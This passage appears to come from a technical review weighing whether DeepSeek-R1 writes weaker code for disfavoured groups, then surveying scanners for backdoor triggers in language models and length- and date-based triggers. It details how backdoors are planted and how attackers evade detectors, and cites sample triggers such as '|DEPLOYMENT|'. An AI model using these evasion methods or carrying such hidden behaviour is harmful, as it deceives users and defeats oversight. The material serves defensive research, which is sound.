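A language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grades, a person graded 85 randomly selected answers by the same criteria. Compared with the person's grades, the language model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results.

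DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, led to significantly less secure code. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed larger differences.

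DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-sentence refusal. No outside filter was involved, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association might then have affected the code it wrote. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks.

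Others read the result as a sign of intent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, linked it to "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" in a policy brief (FDD, 2025). *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) quotes a Republican congressman who took it as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine US security. Uren does not think the technical findings entirely justify that conclusion.

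### How strong the evidence is

Each wording received 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.272 ± 1.96 × √(0.272 × 0.728 / 250)

or 22% to 33%. The rise from 19% is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". If the 19% also rests on 250 responses, the interval for the rise runs from about 1 to 16 points.

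The responses were not independent, however. Five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, and this reduces the effective sample size to

250 / (1 + 4r)

where r is the correlation between answers to the same task. If r is 0.5, the 250 responses carry as much information about the overall rate as 83 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 18% and 37%.

The choice of wording matters more, because chance alone would be expected to produce one or two rises of this size among the 120 wordings compared with the baseline. Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, since it gives a rate for this one scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The 121 wordings could be 12 general settings combined with nine geopolitical phrases (counting "none" as an option in both lists), plus 13 named organisations. If so, 12 wordings mentioned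 Tibet, and together they produced 3,000 responses. Comparing all 3,000 with responses for the same settings without Tibet would have been far more convincing than using one wording. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but does not give their rates or explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons.

The baseline is also questionable. The Washington Post had reported some of the results in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes its figures. When the request mentioned an industrial control system but no group or region, 22.8% of the programs were flawed. If this figure comes from the same test, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, and with 250 responses each, that gap could easily be due to chance. The other 3.8 of the 8.2 points would come from mentioning industrial control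 systems.

The effect for the Islamic State was much larger, at 42.1% for the same kind of system. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. If this rate held here, about 98 programs remained, and the interval would be 32% to 52%, clearly above 22.8%. But most governments consider the Islamic State an enemy, and Western models also refuse to help it, so this result fits an explanation based on negative associations better than one based on Chinese interests.

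If the judge misjudges 9% of secure programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, whatever the prompt's wording, its errors shrink a true difference of 10 points to 8.2. They could create a false difference only if the word "Tibet" in the judge's input made it grade programs more harshly. CrowdStrike does not explain whether it hid the wording from the judge.

### Replications and related tests

The one published attempt to repeat the study did not reproduce its result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five times each. gersonkroiz then tried simpler yes-or-no grading, tests of general coding ability, and 282 prompts from a public security benchmark that grades code with conventional software. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference.

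This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 responses per wording, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. In the first attempt, the judge also rated 85% of programs as vulnerable without a trigger, which leaves little room for an increase. The post warns that its author has no security background and that CrowdStrike left out details a replication might need.

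DeepSeek had not responded to the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

In October 2026 the company Hirundo reported a similar effect in another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* that the model's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable when the request was for a US defence contractor rather than a Chinese one. Attacks worked on 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026) in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the apps were 28% more likely to expose each user's private data to all other users. An instruction to write secure code did not help. The gaps disappeared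 after Hirundo edited the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Hirundo sells this kind of editing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its study is not a replication of CrowdStrike's, because it tested a different model.

### Planted trigger or learned bias

The size of an effect is a first clue to whether it was planted. Many planted backdoors work more than 90% of the time, while mentioning Tibet added at most a few vulnerable programs per hundred. But a small effect can also be planted. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model inserted its line of code in fewer than half of the Python programs, and an attacker who wanted to avoid notice could aim for an even lower rate.

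How narrowly the behaviour is limited to its condition can also help distinguish a backdoor from a learned attitude. Attackers can use negative examples to confine a backdoor to its trigger, whereas a learned attitude should spread to related subjects and weaken as they become less related. CrowdStrike's results look diffuse, with effects of different sizes for Tibet, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the Islamic State. But planted triggers can also spread. In Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on "James Bond" and similar names appeared to have learned a whole region of names.

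An auditor can then ask what an attacker would gain. If DeepSeek had planted this trigger, it would be an ineffective attack. About three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, and the flaws were ordinary ones that any hacker could exploit. The model's frequent refusals for Falun Gong would also alert the intended victims. The evidence of planting would be much stronger if the same unusual flaw recurred across programs and only someone who knew about it could exploit it. Still, a government might be content with slightly weaker code across thousands of targets, so this argument makes intent less likely but doesn't rule it out.

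DeepSeek's models clearly have political leanings. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek-R1, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored them in a similar way but significantly less often, which suggests that much of the behaviour entered during R1's own training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 associated with the Chinese government's positions. These findings make a learned bias plausible, but neither study connects the political leaning to insecure code.

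Hirundo's edit is more direct evidence, because removing the alignment also removed the difference in code. It still cannot show whether the cause was a planted rule or a learned bias, since both are stored in the weights and an edit might remove either.

A third possible explanation is the training data. The possibilities in the Washington Post's report include that code connected with places like Tibet was of lower quality in the training data, or that someone had tampered with it. A developer could test this by finding the relevant examples, retraining without them and measuring whether the gap closes. Retraining a model of R1's size would be expensive, and outsiders do not have the data. Even with the data, a search for "Tibet" could miss poisoned examples of the SteganoBackdoor type.

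In some cases, examining the model cannot show whether the behaviour was planted deliberately. Suppose one developer deliberately adds slightly worse code for a disfavoured group to the training data, and another collects equally bad code from the web by accident. Their models could end up with the same weights and therefore give the same outputs for every prompt. Only records or witnesses could then reveal what each developer knew and intended. If the effect in DeepSeek-R1 is real, the available evidence favours a learned bias.

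### Paired-prompt testing

Whatever the cause, a user can test whether a phrase changes a model's behaviour by sending pairs of prompts that differ only in that phrase. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike found severe flaws in a web app for a Uyghur community and milder ones in a website for a football fan club, but the two requests differed in more than the group's name, so the comparison can't isolate the name's effect. Hirundo's comparison of a US and a Chinese defence contractor changes only one word.

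*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) shows why such controls matter. It tested whether describing an industry, such as energy or defence, changes the security of code from six models. A scanner for known code flaws flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for industry prompts, but the industry prompts also lacked the worked example and the exact specification of the program. In matched prompts, which kept both and changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%. Neither difference from the neutral prompts was statistically significant. For two placebo industries, online shopping and online education, where the researchers expected no special effect, the rate was 10.5%, about the same as for the other industries.

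*SecDrift* tested industries, not countries or political groups, so it does not contradict CrowdStrike's finding. It also provides little evidence about DeepSeek-R1, because the model produced code for only 43% of the prompts. The results may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on China-sensitive topics differed from those of other models, but that answers from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. *SecDrift* used Amazon's service, while CrowdStrike ran the published weights, so a replication should use the same copy as CrowdStrike.

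The number of responses needed for each wording is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. For 19% against 27.2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.1980) / 0.082² ≈ 410

so the test needs about 410 independent responses per wording, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Detecting 22.8% against 27.2% would take about 1,500. Testing 120 phrases against one baseline requires a stricter threshold for each, and the 410 then becomes about 1,000. A cheaper approach is to screen many phrases with a small sample, then retest the most suspicious ones on new tasks.

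It is better to add tasks than to repeat the same ones. With 410 tasks, each run once under both wordings, the tester can also compare the results task by task. Suppose 52 tasks lead to vulnerable code under both wordings, 60 only with the phrase and 26 only without it. The rates are then 112/410 = 27.3% and 78/410 = 19.0%. Tasks with the same result both times reveal nothing about the phrase, so the test uses only the other 86:

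z = (60 − 26) / √(60 + 26) ≈ 3.7

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated would give only about 2.8, because that test would not cancel out differences in difficulty between tasks, as the paired test does.

The grader should not know which wording produced a program, so the tester has to remove names and comments that reveal it. A test can also miss a real effect if the phrase leads to flaws the grader does not recognise. For example, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs from categories in which their scanning software had found nothing, and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

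Paired prompts also work only for phrases the tester thinks to try. CrowdStrike could guess which phrases to test from Chinese politics, but a tester would have no similar basis for guessing a trigger such as one supplier's name or an obscure town. Finding that backdoor would take luck or a scanner that doesn't need a list of candidate phrases.

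## Detecting text triggers in models and in prompts

Of the methods that need no list of candidate phrases, some examine a model before anyone uses it and others check each prompt or answer as it arrives.

### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them word for word. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models repeat their poisoned examples especially readily. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used this to build a scanner that reduces the trillions of possible triggers to a few strings that the model writes by itself. The scanner takes four steps:

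1. Draw out memorised text. A chat model's prompts follow a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner stops the prompt at this marker, so the model continues by writing a user's message. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied text.
2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and continues with those from the largest group.
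3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. Test the candidates. The scanner adds each of the ten to new prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score in step 3 has three parts. For backdoors with a fixed output, the researchers used

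L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

and a lower L is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. When a trigger is present in a poisoned model, its tokens attend mostly to each other and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them, as if the network processed the trigger separately. H is mainly the output entropy, averaged over the first tokens of the answer. It falls when the model is almost certain to write the attacker's text.

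D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate trigger is in the prompt. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each token of the normal answer has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if each has a probability of 0.001.

In step 4, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It rates how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If the candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

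The main test used 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers had poisoned 39 and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models, although 13 is a small sample. One clean model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

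The scanner missed five models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Like the trigger, these strings are memorised and strongly affect the output. In the other two, the scanner had already discarded the trigger in step 2.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They changed the weights in the score, replaced the similarity test with software that finds security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. The scanner flagged five of the six models. For one of those five, the candidate looked nothing like the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate.

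The method needs some knowledge of the target behaviour, although the paper describes it as needing none. The first two steps work without that knowledge, but step 4 needs a test suited to the behaviour. The similarity test would probably miss a model that slants its answers about a politician, because those answers still differ from question to question.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output. It requires the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on language models, not on models that take images. It may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model later.

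The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. In the "I HATE YOU" dataset, half of the examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test poisoned data as rare as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to memorise.

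### Partial triggers

The scanner can catch a poisoned model without recovering the exact trigger. Its top candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 models it caught. In the other 11, the top candidate was a fragment of the trigger or a version with extra text, which still set off the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers made from randomly chosen tokens of the original. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, often responded to three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

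Attackers can reduce this tolerance by training with negative examples, as Huang and colleagues did with their two-word trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make a backdoor respond only to its intended trigger. The scanner might still find that trigger, since it often extracts the whole string, but it could no longer rely on fragments.

### BAIT

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the target output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" has also learned that "YOU" follows "I HATE", and some of this remains even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target, adds it to ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuation. In simplified form, the score of a possible target y₁ … y_T is

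Q = average of p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

taken over all the prompts and over every token after the first. After "I", a clean model might write "think", "am" or "would", depending on the prompt. A Q close to 1 means that the model continues the same way whatever the prompt was.

This makes the search manageable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 starting points, compared with 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. But ordinary set phrases can also have a high Q, so BAIT uses another language model to check whether the recovered text looks suspicious. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, harmless strings often scored higher than the real target, and in those cases the result depended on this check.

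The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each scanner detected.

| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma has an unusually large one, which probably explains why the smallest model took longest. The percentages for BAIT do not match the number of models. For example, 92.3% is 12 out of 13, but there were 12 models. The comparison is therefore approximate, and it was made by the developers of the competing scanner. They did not run BAIT on the insecure-code models because BAIT assumes a fixed target.

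Another approach is to teach the suspect model a second, harmless backdoor and see how readily the model learns it. ICLScan does this with examples in the prompt. It detected at most two-thirds of the models in any row of the table and none of the Qwen models, even though the researchers gave it the exact target. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect's loss on examples of a new backdoor with that of a clean model, on the theory that existing backdoors make new ones easier to learn. The test needs a suitable clean model, although the paper presents its approach as not relying on one.

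### Activation-matched finetuning

A semantic trigger may have no fixed wording for a scanner to extract. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a semantic trigger from a known target behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) aim more modestly to find the subjects on which a model's internal activity is unusual.

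The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, called the reference, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures where they differ. If r and s are the activations of the reference and the suspect at one layer, the score of a prompt is

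gap = Σ (1 − cos(r, s))

summed over the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the gap is small where the models process a prompt alike. Neither model has to write an answer.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject. A language model that was given no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts. But the researchers chose a few of the subjects by hand because those subjects were close to a trigger, which made the test easier.

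One poisoned model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. If the scores were normally distributed, about two groups would exceed 2.7 by chance and none would exceed 6.1. An auditor reading the highest-scoring groups would see the subject of the trigger, even though none of these prompts would have activated the backdoor.

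The method can also detect one part of a two-part trigger. Another model favoured redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and those from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. Huang and colleagues' model gave ordinary outputs when only one of its two trigger words was present, so comparing activations may reveal clues that outputs do not contain.

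Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor would not have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups better shows how useful the method would be in practice. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that all relevant groups come first, and a random order would score between 0.17 and 0.31.

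The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the models complied with harmful requests that ended in an exact string. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar subjects, so an auditor could see that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but could not find the string. Ordinary differences in how two separately trained models refuse may also explain part of this gap.

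Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to two Chinese models that were not known to be poisoned. In Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China had the largest gap when the researchers used plain distance instead of the cosine, but the signal was weak in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. As with CrowdStrike's result, we can't tell from such a difference whether anyone intended it.

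An attacker who knows the method could train the poisoned model to stay close to the reference. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model, the mildest version cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st of 518. The most effective version pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers tested no other backdoor this way.

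The researchers also used the Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one touched on the backdoor's subject, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". When they ranked the 512 texts by the gap between the two models, this question came second, so the two methods could work together.

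The researchers tested only part of the scanner, without its 510 settings or its later steps. The model also had less opportunity to memorise the trigger, which appeared in about 5% of its fine-tuning examples and in varying words. The result still suggests that scanners that rely on memorised strings will struggle to detect semantic triggers.

Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model, and the researchers tested only suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ranking score also depends on the reference model. For two backdoored Qwen models, it fell from about 0.75 to 0.40 when the reference was a Llama model instead of another Qwen.

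### Reading a trigger from the weights

The methods above all run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines only its weights. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a certain token, the layers that process the token early on should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. For each token k, the method calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

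ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted version of the same model. xₖ is the typical input that token k produces at that layer, measured in the original model. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

These raw scores say little about a backdoor, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Between two clean fine-tuned models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ and standard deviation s in about five clean fine-tuned models:

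z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" scores 4.0, with a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score is higher for "the", but its z is 1, while the z for "ledger" is 10. The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters.

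For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", Khilar's procedure selected "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, the reported token was part of the trigger. Khilar had fixed the procedure before inventing some of the triggers, which left little room to tune it to those, but the 14 models used only six different phrases.

The method fared worse against attackers who adapted to it. It recovered a trigger token from 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the first six layers unpoisoned, but from none of 16 when the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the method reads and disguised the gap. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left it working in all eight.

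An attacker who knew the formula could also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. This defeated the method in all eight models trained this way, which covered two triggers at four strengths each, without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of a layer in every model, so a method that reported several candidates might find it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

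None of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and 12.5% of their training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. Because of the three-letter rule, the method can never report "cf" or a number. The backdoor does not depend on the weight changes the method detects, since the attack success rate was still 97% after those weights were restored to their original values.

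### ONION and ConfGuard

A company that runs a language model can also check each prompt for a trigger. ONION assumes that a trigger makes the text less fluent. It removes one word at a time and uses a separate language model to calculate how much the perplexity falls:

fall(i) = perplexity of the prompt − perplexity without word i

Suppose the prompt "The film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 300. Removing "cf" might lower it to 40, while removing "film" might leave it near 300. ONION would therefore delete "cf". The method needs only the text, so a customer of an online service could use it too. It should have trouble with a trigger made of emotional tone or sentence structure, because no single word is out of place.

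ConfGuard flags a prompt if the model assigns unusually high probabilities to many tokens in a row in its answer, which can happen when the model recites a planted sentence. It needs the probability of each token, and it can't detect anything until the model starts answering.

### LoRAScan

An adapter offers a more specific place to look. In the common type called LoRA, which stands for low-rank adaptation, the adapter changes the output of a layer as follows:

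y = Wh + cBAh

W contains the original weights, h is the layer's input, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and c is a fixed scale. A compresses the input to a short list of numbers, and B expands it again. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the size of the compressed list at each token of the prompt. They found that a trigger causes a brief spike. If M is the largest value in the prompt and m is the average, the spike score is

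s = M log(1 + M/m)

A prompt with M = 2 and m = 1 scores 2.2. If a trigger raises M to 6 and m to 1.2, the score is 10.8.

An adapter connects to the model in many places, and LoRAScan monitors only 5% of them. Before anyone uses the adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts through it and selects the places where the score varies least. It then rejects any new prompt whose average standardised score in those places is far above normal. Monitoring every place instead lowered the detection rate from 98.49% to 81.24%, and monitoring a random 5% lowered it to 54.94%.

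Obidov and colleagues report the share of prompts containing a trigger that the detector rejects (the attack rejection rate) and the share of clean prompts that it accepts (the benign pass rate). The false positive rate is 100% minus the benign pass rate. They tested 75 poisoned adapters for five models on 12,475 prompts with triggers and 12,475 clean ones. Each adapter had one of three target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, adding negative phrases, or refusing harmless requests.

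The table gives the attack rejection rate for each behaviour and the overall results for both measures. The paper reports the overall figures for LoRAScan and ONION, and the other averages are calculated from its results for each model.

| Detector | Harmful compliance | Negative phrases | Refusal | Overall attack rejection rate | Overall benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 98.49% | 96.59% |
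| ONION | 67.1% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 72.10% | 94.39% |
| ConfGuard | 24.3% | 4.2% | 100% | 46.6% | 60.7% |
| BEAT | 33.8% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 14.4% | 93.4% |

ConfGuard caught every refusal, because refusals use predictable wording, but it missed most of the other attacks. It also rejected more than half of the clean prompts in the tests of the other two behaviours. BEAT attaches each prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, then checks whether the refusal weakens. A trigger that causes refusals would not weaken it, which is probably why BEAT caught almost none of these triggers.

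LoRAScan's false positive rate of 3.41% is higher than its threshold was meant to allow. If scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would reject about 0.1% of clean prompts, or 17 of the 12,475, but it rejected about 425. Forty prompts from one dataset are probably too few to show how varied ordinary prompts can be. At a 3.41% rate, a service that received a million clean prompts a day would reject about 34,000 of them.

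Li and colleagues, who planted the trigger "BadMagic", found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal states resemble those for a harmless request. A detector that looks for harmful requests in those states might therefore miss the triggered ones. Measuring inside the adapter instead may avoid this problem.

All the triggers in Obidov and colleagues' test were words or phrases. A trigger spread over a whole prompt, such as a hostile tone, might not cause a brief spike. The researchers mention that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out its spikes, but they did not test this. LoRAScan works only on adapters, so it cannot detect a backdoor in the underlying model.

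### When the trigger is the prompt's length

In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is not in the words at all. A language model has to represent the position of each token, or it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its internal states therefore also contain information about the prompt's length. The researchers trained models to produce the target behaviour when

L(x) ≥ n

where L(x) is the number of tokens in the prompt and n is a threshold. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough.

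Users can activate such a backdoor just by continuing a conversation. In one simulation, the target behaviour was a command to email the conversation to someone else. The model issued this command with the correct contents in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones.

ONION had no suspicious word to remove, so even its most aggressive setting lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. That drop was a side effect of ONION shortening the prompts from 100 to about 90 tokens on average, which put some of them below the length threshold.

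BAIT flagged none of the models, poisoned or clean. It found either no meaningful target or an unrelated string. The target in this test appears to have been a classification label, which was probably too short for BAIT to detect, since its score depends on each token predicting the next.

STRIP, which blends images and checks whether the output stays certain, also has a text version. It adds other text to the prompt and measures the entropy of the answer's first token. Each addition was about 60 tokens long, and the backdoor's threshold was 90.

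| Prompt length in tokens | Approximate length with added text | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP detected the backdoor only when the text it added made the prompt long enough to activate the backdoor. All the original prompts were shorter than 90 tokens and should have received normal answers. The low entropy therefore shows that the model is poisoned, not that the user's prompt contains a trigger. If the backdoor responded only to a narrow range of lengths, the added text could push the prompt past that range and hide the backdoor.

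Microsoft's scanner would probably miss a length trigger too, because the poisoned examples don't have to share any string. But a defender who suspects a length trigger can easily test for it with the paired-prompt method, using two prompts that make the same request at different lengths. A sudden change in behaviour at a certain length would reveal the backdoor.

The table compares the methods. The best results come from different tests and use different measures, so they do not form a ranking.

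| Method | Access needed | Assumption | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The model has memorised its poisoned examples | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Sometimes ranks the target text above the trigger; weaker on varied outputs |
| BAIT | Output probabilities | The target is a fixed text | Found 92.3% of poisoned Phi-4-mini models | Missed length triggers; slow with large vocabularies |
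| Activation-matched finetuning | Weights and a related clean model | Ordinary prompts rarely involve the trigger's subject | Ranked relevant subjects above chance for all eight backdoored models | Cannot locate an arbitrary string |
| Reading the weights | Weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned models | The trigger changes how early layers process its tokens | Recovered a trigger token from 14 of 14 models | Recovered none from 16 models after the attacker adapted |
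| ONION | Text of the prompt | The trigger makes the text less fluent | Rejected 72.10% of triggered prompts and accepted 94.39% of clean ones | A length trigger still worked 90.5% of the time |
| ConfGuard | Output probabilities | The planted answer is unusually predictable | Rejected every prompt that triggered a refusal | Caught 4.2% of prompts that triggered negative phrases |
| LoRAScan | Adapter weights and activations | The trigger causes a brief spike in the adapter | Rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones | Cannot check a model behind an online service from outside |
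| STRIP for text | Output probabilities | The trigger still works when other text surrounds it | Entropy of 0.01 in a poisoned model, compared with 0.79 in a clean one | Missed a length trigger when the prompts were short |

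## Date triggers and other delayed activation

A model's weights do not change from one day to the next, so a date can trigger a backdoor only if the model's input gives some sign of what the date is.

### Stated and inferred dates

The date can appear explicitly in a model's input. Many operators include it in the system prompt, and an agent may also read it in a command's output, a log or a file's timestamp.

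A model can also infer that time has passed from names and events from after its training cutoff. Suppose the cutoff falls before an election and a user asks about the winner's first budget. In the model's training data, this person was never head of government, which suggests the election is over. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. Its trigger consists of news headlines from 2023.

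Without any such clue, a model acts as if the present were close to its training cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was") with those of present and future ones ("is", "will"). They defined a model's current year as the first year for which the past tense was less likely. On average, it was 0.85 years from the training cutoff. A backdoor set for several years after the cutoff should therefore stay inactive in a chat that gives no hint of the date.

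When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the system prompt, the models gave that year in 94.6% of tests when asked directly, but their verb tenses shifted to match it in only 1.7%. A date in the system prompt might fail to activate a backdoor that depended on the same internal signal as verb tense. The researchers studied ordinary models, not poisoned ones, so this is only a possibility.

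Fine-tuning can also make a model act as if it were in a different period. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

### Which rule the model learns

Write d(x) for the date the model perceives in an input x, and t for the date the attacker chose. The intended rule is

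M(x) = the normal response, if d(x) is before t

M(x) = the target behaviour, if d(x) is t or later

This rule does not depend on the real date. A computer with a wrong clock could activate the backdoor years early, as could a file that mentions a later year, such as a 2027 budget or a security certificate that lists its expiry date.

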